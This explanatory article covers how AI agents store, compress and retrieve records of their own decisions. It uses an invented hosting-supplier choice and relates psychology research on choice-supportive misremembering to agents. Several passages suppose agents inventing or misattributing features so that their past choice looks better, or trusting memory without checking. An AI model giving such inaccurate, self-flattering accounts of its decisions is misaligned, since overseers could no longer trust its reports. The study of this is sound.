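# How AI agents misremember their own decisions, and what research on human choice memory predicts

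## How an agent stores and recalls its own decisions

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text a fragment at a time) that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task in steps. As it works, it makes choices, such as which software library to install, which flight to book, or which supplier to hire. Many agents now work on the same project for weeks and keep written notes between sessions. When someone later asks such an agent why it picked one option over another, its answer depends on those notes and can be wrong. Psychologists' research on how people misremember their own choices suggests errors to look for in agents. But an agent's memory is built from files and search, so it helps to know first how the agent records a decision in those files and later retrieves it.

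### Why a model needs a memory store

A language model draws on two sources when it answers, its weights and its context. The weights are numbers that training fixed before the task began. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines context as the set of tokens (words and word fragments) available to the model when it generates text. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can read at once. The weights hold no record of what an agent did in an earlier session, and the context no longer holds one after that session closes. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, call such models stateless.

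In an example from UT Austin teaching slides, a user points out on Monday that one line of an agent's code breaks on students' Windows machines. The repair takes forty minutes, including one wrong fix. On Wednesday the user asks for a related addition to the same project. The agent starts with an empty context and writes the same faulty line again.

The remedy is to save text outside the model, in a memory store, and put some of it back into the context window later. Anthropic tried this on a database task in which every question opened a new session and only a folder of notes carried over. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a reward of 0.655 without the notes and 0.838 with them, according to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the work. The task tested whether the notes improved later work, not whether the agent could recall a choice it had made.

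### Two hosting suppliers

Take an invented case. On 3 March an agent has to find a company to host a charity's website, on a budget of $500 a month. It compares supplier A with supplier B, finds five good and five bad features in each, and chooses A. The session log contains everything the agent read and wrote, and it ends like this:

> On 3 March, I chose supplier A because it fits the budget and someone answers the phone at night. B's uptime guarantee is much better, but I accept the risk of more downtime with A because the site can be down for a few hours without harm.

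After the session, the agent saves two lines for later use:

> 3 March: chose supplier A over supplier B for hosting.
> A fits the budget and has 24-hour phone support. B was too expensive.

Here are the twenty features from the log, with what became of each.

| Supplier A (chosen) | In the summary? | Supplier B (rejected) | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: $410 a month | Yes, without the figure | Good: 99.99% uptime guarantee | **Lost** |
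| Good: phone support at all hours | Yes | Good: automatic scaling | **Lost** |
| Good: daily backups | **Lost** | Good: servers in three countries | **Lost** |
| Good: month-to-month contract | **Lost** | Good: protection against attacks | **Lost** |
| Good: free migration | **Lost** | Good: detailed usage reports | **Lost** |
| Bad: 99.5% uptime guarantee | **Lost** | Bad: $640 a month | Yes, without the figure |
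| Bad: 2 TB storage limit | **Lost** | Bad: twelve-month contract | **Lost** |
| Bad: ten days to set up | **Lost** | Bad: support by email only | **Lost** |
| Bad: six-hour outage in January | **Lost** | Bad: fee for restoring a backup | **Lost** |
| Bad: clumsy control panel | **Lost** | Bad: fee for exporting data | **Lost** |

Nothing in the summary is false. But seventeen of the twenty features have gone, among them every weakness of A and every strength of B. So has the one consideration that the agent weighed against its own choice. (A 99.5% guarantee allows about three and a half hours of downtime in a month; 99.99% allows about four minutes.)

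On 14 April someone asks the agent what it chose, why, and what B offered. The two-line summary is enough to answer the first question and part of the second, but all it contains about B is a complaint about the price. This summary is lopsided by design, and only experiments can show whether real models drop features in such a one-sided way.

### From the event to the answer

Between March and April the decision passes through several operations. *MEMTRACE* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into updating memory, reading memory and generating an answer. It is useful to split updates further into writing an entry for the first time and rewriting it later.

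An agent's session leaves a log, or transcript, which is a verbatim record if it is kept unchanged. Extraction then turns the log into entries for the memory store. According to *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026), some systems skip extraction and keep the raw text, some have a model distil the text into separate units of information, and others have the model fill in a fixed form.

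When a model distills the conversation, what it keeps depends heavily on its instructions. The prompt in *PSD* (2026) limits the model to five memories from each segment of a conversation, preferably three or four, and forbids copying text directly. Under those rules, the twenty supplier features could survive only if the model combined several in one entry and reworded them. The prompt in *MemCode* (2026) is less restrictive and asks for dense facts that make sense on their own. The model must still replace "I" with a name, turn "yesterday" into a date and join sentence fragments. These edits are sensible, since an entry reading "I chose it yesterday" is useless later. But they change the wording the first time a memory is stored, and the model can introduce a wrong name or date.

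Other designers lean towards keeping more. The prompt in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) calls for every important fact and includes the warning that "missing a fact means it's lost forever". The developers of all three prompts designed them for conversations, and none has a slot for the options an agent rejected. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) comes closer to a decision record because its extractor can label an entry as a decision and attach a quotation from the source message. A quotation such as "supplier A. It fits the budget" would still omit supplier B's features.

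Part of the difficulty is that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) notes. On 3 March, for example, nobody had yet asked what B offered.

Consolidation means rewriting entries already in the store. In people, it is the process that stabilises and reorganises experiences in long-term memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes agent systems that pursue a similar idea by repeatedly compressing records of past work. Consolidation can happen one fact at a time, as in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks*, where a model compares each new fact with similar entries and decides whether to add it, use it to update an old entry, or do nothing. It can also happen in bulk. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a feature, still a research preview in October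 2026, in which Claude reads an existing store and up to 100 past transcripts, then writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing stale or contradicted entries with the latest value.

Keeping only the latest value works for facts about the present, but it can make the record of a decision inaccurate. Suppose supplier A raises its price to $480 in April and the update overwrites the March price. The stored reason for the agent's choice then includes a price that nobody had quoted when the agent made it.

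Retrieval selects entries and places them in the context window. Many systems select by similarity. Software converts the question and each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the entries whose numbers are closest to the question's. This process can miss a correct entry. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six entries before seeing each task. The right rule was available on 154 occasions and reached the model on 40 of them. The store was persistent, but it held puzzle rules rather than past choices. An agent with twenty entries, one for each feature of each supplier, would have the same problem if it could retrieve only six.

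In the last step, the model reads the retrieved text and writes its answer in new sentences, even when its context window contains a perfect log.

### Verbatim logs, extracted facts, running summaries

Memory stores differ mainly in how much of this rewriting happens before anyone asks a question.

A verbatim store keeps the original text almost unaltered. *MemMachine* (2026) presents an open-source system of this type, which stores raw conversational episodes and indexes them sentence by sentence. When a sentence matches a question, the system also retrieves the sentences around it, because a remark in conversation often makes little sense alone. Such a store would still hold all twenty supplier features in April.

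*Fidelity Before Structure* tests verbatim storage in chunks of 512 characters, each overlapping the next by 100, without using a model to store the text. A list of twenty features would probably span more than one chunk, and the second might contain "fee for exporting data" without the name of the supplier that charges it. A model could then attribute the fee to the wrong company, even though the stored text is exact.

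Extracted-fact stores keep short statements instead. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes one called PGR. A model extracts brief facts from the conversation logs, adds the new ones and updates old ones where necessary. After every 50 new facts, the system merges those that are close in meaning and time. PGR keeps the logs only for extraction and searches only the facts, so a feature that extraction missed cannot reach the answer even though the logs still contain it.

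Mem0, another system built on extracted facts, accepts custom instructions for this step. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reprints a set of instructions to include specific details and exact dates, and to write each memory as a paragraph "with a clear narrative structure". A clear narrative can be useful for a personal assistant, but in a decision record it may also hide points that the real comparison of A and B left unresolved. Some systems record each entry's origin, known as its provenance. *Memory-R2* (2026), for example, tags each fact with the turn of dialogue it came from.

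The remaining kind of store holds running summaries or lessons, as in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session begins with a fresh context window, and Claude keeps notes on things like build commands, debugging and the user's preferences. It saves information it thinks would be useful in a future conversation. Each session starts by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of an index file called MEMORY.md. Claude opens the more detailed files when it needs them. A store like this might reduce the whole supplier comparison to "Hosting: use supplier A".

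The log behind such a line may not last. Dolezal (2026), in *Episodic memory for coding agents*, notes that Claude Code can delete transcripts after a default period of 30 days while the one-line lesson stays in memory. The gap from 3 March to 14 April is 42 days, so the note could be all that is left by the time anyone asks about supplier B.

Summaries also replace older material within a single long session when the context window fills up, a process engineers call compaction. AAIF's *Agent memory* describes the result as a "lossy boundary", after which the model continues from a shorter version of that material. An agent that compared the suppliers in the morning may be working from a summary of the comparison by the afternoon.

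A product can change how it stores memory or combine several kinds of storage. On 10 July 2026 Claude's memory changed from a daily summary to individual entries, according to MemOS, a vendor of memory software that cites Anthropic's release notes. Many systems also keep both notes and logs, so a model can check one against the other. *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a set of notes on Anthropic's experiments, describes a case from the video game Pokémon Red. Claude's persistent store placed a building on the wrong side of a mountain, and Claude kept falling off the same ledge. The run that relied on the faulty note never got past the mountain. Another run reached the next city after the note was corrected against the transcript. The error was about a place rather than a choice, but correcting it depended on the transcript having been kept.

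### How stored text differs from human memory

People remember an event by rebuilding it from fragments, general knowledge and inference, not by replaying a recording. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) explains this for a lay audience. Memories can also weaken or change between the event and its recall without anyone intending it.

A stored sentence stays the same until a person or program changes it. The two lines about supplier A contain the same characters on 14 April as on the day they were last written. If the agent's answer in April is wrong, a person or program introduced the error when writing, rewriting, selecting or reading the text. That makes an agent's mistakes easier to investigate than a person's, at least where the system keeps good records. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that tracks every change to a store and shows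 which agent and session a memory came from.

Some designers do build forgetting in. Lam and colleagues propose a scheme that borrows a formula for the relevance of an entry:

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the system last retrieved the entry, η sets how quickly relevance falls, and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, an entry last retrieved 42 days ago has a weight of about 0.25. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.3, the system deletes or archives the entry. The score fades gradually, but the wording stays intact until the system removes the whole entry.

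Other designs rewrite memories when the agent recalls them. Neuroscientists have found that retrieving a memory can make it unstable, so that it has to stabilize again, a process they call reconsolidation. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents. In such a system, asking about the supplier decision could cause the entry to be rewritten. The change would still be a write, with a time and a cause, but its effects may not appear until much later. Deng and colleagues give the example of a system that stores a user's preference correctly, then overwrites it in a bad update long before a question exposes the mistake.

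Reading is the hardest of these steps to inspect, because errors there leave the stored text unchanged. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that assume their memory is accurate without checking it. Gaps in the record cause a related problem. If an agent has only the two-line summary and is asked what supplier B offered, it could reply that the record doesn't include that, or look for the original log. It could also list five features that hosting companies usually offer, some of which might be right.

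## Four ways people misremember their choices

An agent recalling a choice between hosting suppliers might invent five features for supplier B that hosting companies usually offer. It might also remember a real feature, B's automatic scaling, but attribute it to supplier A. A reader can't tell these two mistakes apart without the log. Psychologists have found both, along with two others, in people trying to remember their own choices.

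*Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which people chose between options and later tried to remember what each had been like. It covers memory errors that make the chosen option look better than it was or the rejected option look worse, and sorts them into misattribution, fact distortion, false memory and selective forgetting.

### The four errors

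The review illustrates the types with a choice between two houses. Someone picks a house with a hole in the roof over one with a wonderful view, and later remembers that the chosen house had the view. An agent can misremember its choice of supplier in the same ways, and each error below favours A, the supplier it chose.

| Error | In the log | Recalled in April |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | B had automatic scaling | A had automatic scaling |
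| Fact distortion | A took ten days to set up | A took five days to set up |
| False memory | Nothing about a free domain name | A included a free domain name |
| Selective forgetting | A had daily backups and a six-hour outage | A had daily backups |

Misattribution means remembering a feature, good or bad, correctly but assigning it to the wrong option, as when someone blames B for A's clumsy control panel. Psychologists often use the word for any confusion about where a memory came from, but Lind and colleagues restrict it to confusion between the options.

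Fact distortion means attributing a feature to the right option but misremembering its value. For example, the agent might recall B's $640 price as $700. If it still recalls $640 but now considers that outrageous, only its opinion has changed, so this isn't fact distortion.

A false memory is a feature that the person recalls but that was never presented for either option. Selective forgetting means remembering the chosen option's strengths and the rejected option's weaknesses at a higher rate than the chosen option's weaknesses and the rejected option's strengths. It is the only one of the four in which everything the person recalls can be true. The two-line summary of the supplier choice has this pattern.

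All four definitions cover only errors that favor the choice. Attributing B's data-export fee to A is also a source error, but it isn't choice-supportive because it makes the chosen supplier look worse. To score an error, a researcher therefore has to decide which features are good and which are bad, and that can depend on who is choosing. A twelve-month contract is a drawback for a charity that may want to switch suppliers, but a benefit for one that fears a price rise.

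### Hard cases

Suppose the agent says in April that A included protection against attacks. The log lists that feature under B, so this is misattribution. If neither supplier had offered it, the same claim would be a false memory. A reviewer who checks only A's features would find the claim wrong in both cases but couldn't tell which error it was. The reviewer also needs the rejected supplier's features, which the two-line summary leaves out.

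Lind and colleagues separate these errors because they may have different causes. To misattribute a feature, a person must have taken it in and retrieved it, whereas a false memory isn't based on a feature the person took in.

Errors about numbers are harder to classify. If the agent recalls that A guaranteed 99.99% uptime, the definitions allow us to say either that it distorted A's real figure of 99.5% or that it moved B's figure to A. If it also recalls that B guaranteed 99.5%, it has probably swapped the two figures. If it instead recalls 99.9% for A, a figure that neither supplier offered, fact distortion is the better label. This problem comes up whenever the options have features that can be compared directly, which psychologists call alignable. Many of the experiments on people mostly avoid it by giving each option features that the other lacks.

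Memory tests also count some guesses as misattribution. Someone may remember that one of the suppliers had automatic scaling, forget which one, and reason that it was probably the one they picked.

*The Effect of Choice on Memory and Value for Consumer Products*, a Purdue dissertation, concerns the "chosen-item effect", in which people remember items they chose better than items they passed over. An agent might similarly keep all ten features of A and lose all ten of B, which would make the decision much harder to revisit. But on balance the forgetting would not favour A, because the agent would remember A's weaknesses as well as its strengths and forget both for B.

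### An experiment with roommates and job candidates

Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, gave students descriptions of two job candidates, blind dates or roommates and asked them to pick one. Each option had good and bad features. When the researchers tested the features beforehand, an average of 21 of 22 raters agreed on whether a feature was good or bad.

In the roommate problem, as in the supplier choice, each option had five good and five bad features. One roommate came from England, was good at resolving conflicts and often passed out drunk at parties. The other came from California, was happy to lend out a car and left dirty laundry around the room.

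After choosing, the students spent about 5 or 45 minutes on unrelated questionnaires. They then received a list that mixed features from the descriptions with new ones. For each feature, they had to say which option it came from, or that it was new. Psychologists call this a source recognition test. It requires source monitoring, which means judging where a remembered item came from.

One group did the roommate task in reverse, by crossing out the person they did not want. The researchers counted the remaining person as their choice.

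### The asymmetry score

To measure how far a student's answers leaned towards one option, the researchers started with this sum:

raw score = (share of positive features attributed to A + share of negative features attributed to B) − (share of negative features attributed to A + share of positive features attributed to B)

The first bracket contains everything that flatters A, and the second everything that flatters B. Imagine a test on the twenty supplier features, ten good and ten bad. Someone attributes six of the good features to A and three to B, and calls one new. They attribute six of the bad features to B and three to A, and again call one new. The result is:

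(0.6 + 0.6) − (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.6

A person who places all twenty features correctly gives each supplier half the good ones and half the bad ones, and scores (0.5 + 0.5) − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0. The maximum score is 2, for someone who attributes every good feature to A and every bad one to B.

A raw score above zero doesn't show that the choice had any effect, because A's strengths may be more memorable even to people who chose B. Mather and colleagues therefore standardised the scores within each scenario by subtracting the average across all participants and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of the scores' spread. They then multiplied the scores of everyone who had chosen B by −1, so that a positive number always meant a lean towards the person's own choice.

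For example, if the average raw score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the person with a raw score of 0.6 gets (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 1. Her asymmetry score is 1 if she chose A and −1 if she chose B. These scores should average zero when choices don't help predict how people attribute features.

The standardised score compares a person with other participants, not with the truth. Someone in the same group who chose B and remembers every feature correctly has a raw score of 0, which becomes −0.5 after standardising and 0.5 after the change of sign. She counts as mildly choice-supportive despite a perfect memory, because she leans towards B more than the others do.

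Standardising the scores is acceptable for testing whether choices predict memories across a group, but it can fail badly with agents. As Mather and colleagues point out, if every participant picks the same option, the average asymmetry score is zero. A model run a hundred times might well choose supplier A every time. Its standardised score would then be zero however strongly its recall favoured A. The raw score would still show the bias when compared with the score accurate recall would give.

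The raw score has a different weakness. It mixes several errors together. Suppose an agent recognises only the three features in its two-line summary and calls the other seventeen new. It attributes two of the ten good features to A and one of the ten bad features to B, so it scores (0.2 + 0.1) − (0 + 0) = 0.3, even though it hasn't attributed any feature to the wrong supplier. The agent that kept everything about A and nothing about B scores (0.5 + 0) − (0.5 + 0) = 0, the same as an agent with perfect recall. So a researcher also has to check which kinds of answer produced the score.

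### What the students remembered

The students' attributions favoured their own choice in every scenario.

| Scenario | Students | Delay (about) | Features on the test | All features | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 142 | 5 minutes | 16 old, 4 new | .22 | .26 | .07 |
| Blind dates | 75 | 45 minutes | 10 old, 16 new | .22 | .38 | −.19 |
| Roommates, first group | 77 | 45 minutes | 20 old, 6 new | .35 | .45 | .12 |
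| Roommates, second group | 172 | 5 minutes | 20 old, 6 new | .44 | .48 | .20 |
| Roommates, rejection | 207 | 5 minutes | 20 old, 6 new | .28 | .30 | .13 |

The last three columns give average asymmetry scores in standard deviations. In the second roommate group, 88 students picked one roommate and 84 picked the other. Because the split was nearly even, an average of .44 means the two sets of students differed by almost 0.9 standard deviations in how they remembered the same pair of people.

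The table can't show how delay affects scores, because the scenarios also differed in other ways. The 5-minute tests produced both the highest score and one of the two lowest.

Mather and colleagues also calculated separate scores for different kinds of answer. For real features that students attributed to the wrong option, which is misattribution in the strict sense, the average scores ranged from .18 to .35, and all five were statistically significant. When students wrongly attributed new features to an option, they favoured their choice in the job-candidate scenario and in both versions of the second roommate scenario, but not reliably in the other two. Where they did favour it, at least part of the bias must have arisen when they answered, because they had never read the new features before the test.

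Positive features produced most of the effect. Students readily credited their chosen option with positive features that belonged to the other option or to neither. They were much less likely to wrongly attribute negative features to the option they had rejected, and with the blind dates the score for negative features went in the opposite direction, though not significantly. The difference between positive and negative features was significant in every scenario except the job candidates, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold.

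The students also remembered bad features better than good ones. In the second roommate group, students who chose a roommate mistook 54% of the new good features for ones they had read, compared with 15% of the new bad features. The bias may have been stronger for good features because a vague memory leaves more room for a guess that suits the choice. In a few scenarios, students also showed some selective forgetting, but only for good features.

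Despite this bias, the students usually remembered which option a feature belonged to. When they correctly recognised a feature as old, they matched it to the right option at least 74% of the time, and more than 80% of the time in most conditions.

The choices were also imaginary. Mather and colleagues suggest that real choices could strengthen the bias, because people want to believe they chose well, or weaken it, because important decisions leave richer memories.

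Accuracy was much lower in a later study with a longer delay. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, had 80 students make five choices, between cars, apartments, internships, roommates and dating partners, and gave them a surprise memory test two days later. Even when students correctly remembered which option they had chosen, they attributed only 60% of the good features they recognised, and 68% of the bad ones, to the correct option. Guessing would give 50%. As in the earlier study, students attributed more good features to the chosen option than to the rejected one.

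Fifty of the 80 students were wrong about at least one of their own choices. In those cases they favoured the option they believed they had chosen.

### How good the evidence is

Lind and colleagues searched for published and unpublished work up to July 2017 and found only twelve papers that met their criteria. Participants had to choose deliberately between at least two options, each with several features, and receive no new information between the choice and the memory test.

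Nine of the twelve papers dealt mainly with misattribution. Every one that looked for a choice-supportive bias found it, and the review calls the support solid when researchers use recognition tests. The nine papers are not fully independent, since Mather or Henkel wrote or co-wrote five of them, but other groups also found the effect using different materials.

There is much less evidence for the remaining types. Two papers examined fact distortion, and both found errors that favoured the chosen or leading option. The usual source recognition test can't detect this distortion, because a question such as "Which supplier charged $410 a month?" includes the number the person may have misremembered.

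No paper dealt mainly with false memory. The evidence comes from source recognition tests like the one with the roommates, in which people accept features they were never shown and attribute the good ones to the option they chose. But a student who ticks "easy to get along with" for the chosen roommate may only be making a reasonable guess. The evidence would be convincing if people described the options unprompted and included features that nobody had shown them. None of the reviewed studies tested for this.

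Lind and colleagues found partial support for selective forgetting in the roommate and dating results. In the one paper mainly about it, Depping and Freund asked younger and older adults to freely recall travel packages and hospitals, and found no significant bias towards the chosen option.

The type of test matters for agents because most of these experiments gave people a list of features and asked where each belonged, while someone who asks an agent "What did B offer?" gives it no list. The closest human equivalent is free recall, where the evidence is weakest, although Lind and colleagues think people remember past choices that way more often in everyday life. The experiments also used shorter delays. The longest reported in the review was two days, while the agent in the supplier example has to answer after six weeks.

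### Ratings made before the choice

Researchers usually explain these errors as memories shifting towards a choice after people make it, but more recent work by Michael DeKay's group at Ohio State University suggests that some of the shift starts while people are still weighing the options.

Gray and DeKay presented one of these studies as a conference poster. They had 376 people rate 18 features of each of two apartments and then choose an apartment. The same people did this again with two roommates and afterwards took a memory test that included features they had never seen. Another 96 people rated the features without choosing.

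People who made the same choice misremembered differently if they had rated the features differently along the way. With the choice held constant, the odds that a misattribution would favour an option rose by 3.7% for each extra rating point in that option's favour. The increase was 10.4% for selective forgetting and 31.1% for false memory. People can't rate features they haven't seen, so for false memory the researchers used each person's average rating of related features, such as those of the kitchen.

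Gray and DeKay's scoring separates three of the errors in a single test. A real feature counts as misattributed if someone places it with the wrong option, and as forgotten if they place it with neither. A feature they never saw counts as a false memory if they place it with either option. Gray and DeKay excluded correct answers, then checked which option each error made look better.

The choice itself still predicted misattributions in favour of the chosen option after the researchers accounted for the ratings. Selective forgetting, however, tended to favour the option people had turned down. The researchers then ran a similar test on the features people had recognised, which the first analysis had left out, and found an effect in the same direction. Together with Depping and Freund's result, this is a good reason to be careful with the claim that people forget whatever counts against their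 decisions.

*Biased Information Encoding Influences Both Gist and Verbatim Post-Decision Memory* (Falco, Erford and DeKay, 2019) found something similar for numbers in two studies with 506 and 271 online participants. The ratings people made before choosing predicted errors in the exact values they later recalled, but their final choice did not.

People also misremember their decisions in flattering ways outside comparisons of this kind. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* tested whether people remember how generous they have been. Among 579 people who decided freely, the 181 who had fallen short of their own standards recalled being more generous than they had been. The other 398 showed no such bias. Because participants were recalling their own conduct, not the features of a rejected option, the result is better described as related to fact distortion than as a replication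 of it.

Researchers who study people have to ask for ratings to learn what someone thought of each feature before choosing. An agent's full log may already contain the comments it made about each supplier while reading. If the agent later misremembers B's uptime guarantee, an investigator can check whether it had already played down the guarantee on 3 March, before it chose A.

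## Why people misremember choices, and what that predicts for agents

If the agent played down B's guarantee before choosing A, its later mistake began before it had a choice to defend. But if the notes from 3 March are fair to both suppliers and the mistake appears only in April, the cause must come after the choice. Psychologists similarly disagree about what causes choice-supportive errors in human memory. Their four main explanations are inference from the choice, biased encoding, memory for gist, and the wish to avoid regret. Which explanation is right matters for agents because some of these causes have a counterpart in software and others may not.

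### Four explanations

In their roommate study, Mather and colleagues proposed that when people forget which option had a feature, they infer the answer from their choice. They may do this without noticing. For example, someone might remember that one of two job candidates had a master's degree, but not which one. She assumes she hired the better candidate, so she credits the degree to that person. Mather and colleagues compared this to a known error about politics, in which people attribute the statement "I'm pro-choice" to a speaker they know is a Democrat when it came from a Republican.

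Another possibility is that people slant information as they take it in, a stage psychologists call "encoding", and then remember the slanted version well enough. DeKay, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Proleader and antitrailer information distortion and their effects on choice and postchoice memory*, ran four experiments on choosing an apartment. Before deciding, people interpreted information in favour of whichever apartment was ahead and, to a similar degree, against those that were behind. According to Lind and colleagues, this slant predicted what people later remembered.

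A third possible explanation is that people remember the gist of a choice better than its details. Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store the exact details of an experience and its general meaning in parallel, and that delay and interference damage the details more. After a few weeks, a car buyer may retain little more than the impression that the red car was clearly better, and then remember features that fit it.

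Finally, people may misremember choices because they want to have chosen well. The social psychologist Leon Festinger argued that conflicting beliefs cause discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, and that people adjust their beliefs to reduce it. Forgetting the rejected house's wonderful view would reduce that discomfort. But as Mather and colleagues point out, someone who regrets a choice might instead dwell on the strengths of the option they turned down. So this explanation also depends on the assumption that memory reduces regret rather than increasing it.

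The explanations are compatible, and some theories combine them. But they predict different results when someone else makes the choice, or when a person is wrong about what they chose.

### Choosing and receiving

The three psychologists who ran the roommate study tested the first of these situations in 2003. They had 47 students choose between two houses, two roommates and two cars. Another 47 read the same descriptions, rated how typical each option was, and then learned which option in each pair they had been assigned. About 45 minutes later, both groups tried to recall which option each feature had belonged to.

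The average asymmetry score, which is positive when attributions favour a person's own option, was .10 for students who had chosen their option and −.07 for those who had been given one. The −.07 was not reliably different from zero, but the gap between the groups was significant.

Students who had not chosen seemed to use a different rule of thumb. They expected to remember their own option better, so they attributed familiar features to it, whether good or bad, and vaguely familiar ones to the other option. In a further experiment with restaurants, students attributed 12% of the new features to the unassigned restaurant when there was one, and nearly half to the unassigned restaurants when there were three.

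These results are evidence against a general tendency to think well of whatever one has, since that would have biased memory of assigned options too. But they leave other explanations open. The regret explanation also predicts no bias in the assigned group, because those students had no decision of their own to regret. Biased encoding could also explain the gap, because the students who chose were comparing the options as they read, while the others were judging how typical the options were. The groups also differed in how well they remembered which options were theirs. The researchers excluded 18 of the 65 students who had been assigned options for forgetting this, but only 2 of the 49 who had chosen.

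In *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, Benney and Henkel (2006) added a third condition that helps separate the explanations. Some participants chose freely, some believed they had been given an option at random, and some believed the researchers had picked the best option for them based on their personality profile. The study tested 172 adults' memory of restaurants, cinemas, department stores and chewing gum after half an hour.

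In memory, people in the best-interest group favoured their option about as much as people who had chosen freely. The memories of people assigned an option at random leaned slightly towards the one they hadn't received. The best-interest group had made no decision to regret, but like the free choosers, they had a reason to think their option was the better one. Inference from the choice requires such a reason.

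### A false reminder

If people infer features from what they believe they chose, a false belief should bias them as much as a true one. Henkel and Mather saw signs of this in their first experiment, where some students misremembered what they had chosen. The average asymmetry score, measured in favour of the option students thought they had chosen, was .56 for misremembered choices and .28 for correctly remembered ones.

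But students' memories of the options could instead shape their beliefs about which one they chose. A student who vividly remembers the black car's rust may conclude that she must have chosen the red one. To rule this out, Henkel and Mather manipulated students' beliefs in a second experiment. Sixty-one students made their choices and returned a week later. At the top of each test sheet, the researchers had circled the option they said the student had chosen. For two of the four choices they analysed, they had deliberately circled the wrong option.

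Few students noticed the false choices. Four said they thought they had chosen differently, and nine others gave no reasons for at least one of the false choices. Henkel and Mather excluded all 13. The remaining 48 wrote down reasons for choices they had never made. On a five-point scale of how clearly they remembered choosing each option, they averaged 3.34 for the false choices and 3.52 for the real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

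Students' attributions favoured the circled option just as strongly after a false reminder (.50) as after a true one (.47). Their ability to recognise features was also the same after either reminder, at about 80%. But the share of recognised features they matched to the right option fell from about 60% after a true reminder to just under 50% after a false one, no better than chance. Students also rated memories that favoured the circled option as more vivid, including memories of features they had never seen.

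Biased encoding does not easily explain this result. A bias that arose while the students were reading should favour the option they chose, and so weaken the effect of a false reminder. An accurate memory of the gist should do the same. Neither effect was visible after a week, although the standard errors (.11 and .08) are large enough that there could have been a modest contribution.

Encoding may matter more when memories are fresh. DeKay's team tested people without a delay, while Lind and colleagues describe another study in which the choice people believed they had made gained influence relative to their actual choice as the delay grew. Plausibly, first impressions shape early memories and inference takes over as the details fade. But encoding can't fully explain the distortions, even for exact figures. In experiments on choosing patients for surgery, people had all the numbers in front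 of them when they decided, and later recalled those numbers in ways that favoured their choice.

Encoding alone might explain even a bias on features that nobody had presented, although Henkel and Mather also argue that it can't. Gray and DeKay's apartment study found that people's impressions of related features predicted their false memories, so a slanted view of a kitchen might extend to a dishwasher that was never in the description.

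Nor does the false reminder exclude motive. A student who believes she chose the black car may want to think well of it, whatever she actually chose. The evidence on this point is mixed:

- Some psychologists expected older adults to show more bias, because they put more effort into staying positive. Only one of the five studies in the review that compared age groups found this.
- In that study, older people with better executive control showed less bias, although regulating one's emotions is supposed to depend on such control.
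- The same study found that younger adults became more biased after thinking about how they had felt about the options.
- Another study found more bias after a long delay when the options had been closely matched. This favours motive, since a narrow win gives people less reason to infer that the winner was much better. But Lind and colleagues could not find out how many people took part or how long the delay was.

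Deciding also seems to have little effect on how much people remember. For *Decision-making and Memory*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, Helin (2022) had people read a moral dilemma and decide what to do. Making the decision did not change how much of the story they retained a day later, and the kind of decision made no difference over a month. Helin did not test which features people attributed to which option. Her result is compatible with inference from the choice, which changes how people interpret a memory but doesn't require them to forget more of it.

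### An argument about agents

These experiments best support inference from the choice, which doesn't depend on anything obviously peculiar to people. The argument that it applies to agents has three premises: recall relies on the known choice when source detail is missing, an agent's summaries keep the choice and drop the detail, and language models have learned from human text that chosen options tend to be better. If all three are true, an agent that works from summaries will make errors in favour of its choices.

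Research on human memory uses a standard model to separate remembering a source from guessing it. *Trustworthy Tricksters*, a study of memory for cheaters, describes the model. A person recognises an item with probability D. If they recognise it, they remember its source with probability d. If they don't remember the source, they guess a particular source with probability g.

We can apply this to the suppliers. Let g be the probability that a guess favours A, by giving it a good feature or giving B a bad one. If the three probabilities are the same for every feature, and we ignore features that the agent fails to recognise, the expected raw score is:

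raw score = 2D(1 − d)(2g − 1)

Suppose an agent recognises 80% of the features, remembers the source of 20% of those, and guesses in A's favour 70% of the time. Its score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.51. If it remembers the source of 90% of them, the score falls to about 0.06 even though it guesses the same way, and with perfect source memory the score is zero.

Experiments on people support this division. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* cites work showing that expectations affect how people guess a source but not how well they remember it. Source memory can also be very poor. In one experiment in *Source memory for advertisements*, estimates of d, which measures source memory, ranged from 0 to .24 across conditions. People who had forgotten where statements came from tended to guess that the less believable ones were advertisements.

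This premise may not carry over to language models, because a model doesn't have to guess. It can answer that the record doesn't show which supplier had automatic scaling. Whether it does depends on its training and instructions. There is some evidence, though, that a model's earlier choice influences its later judgments. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again after showing them advice that supposedly came from another model. The researchers let the model see its first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

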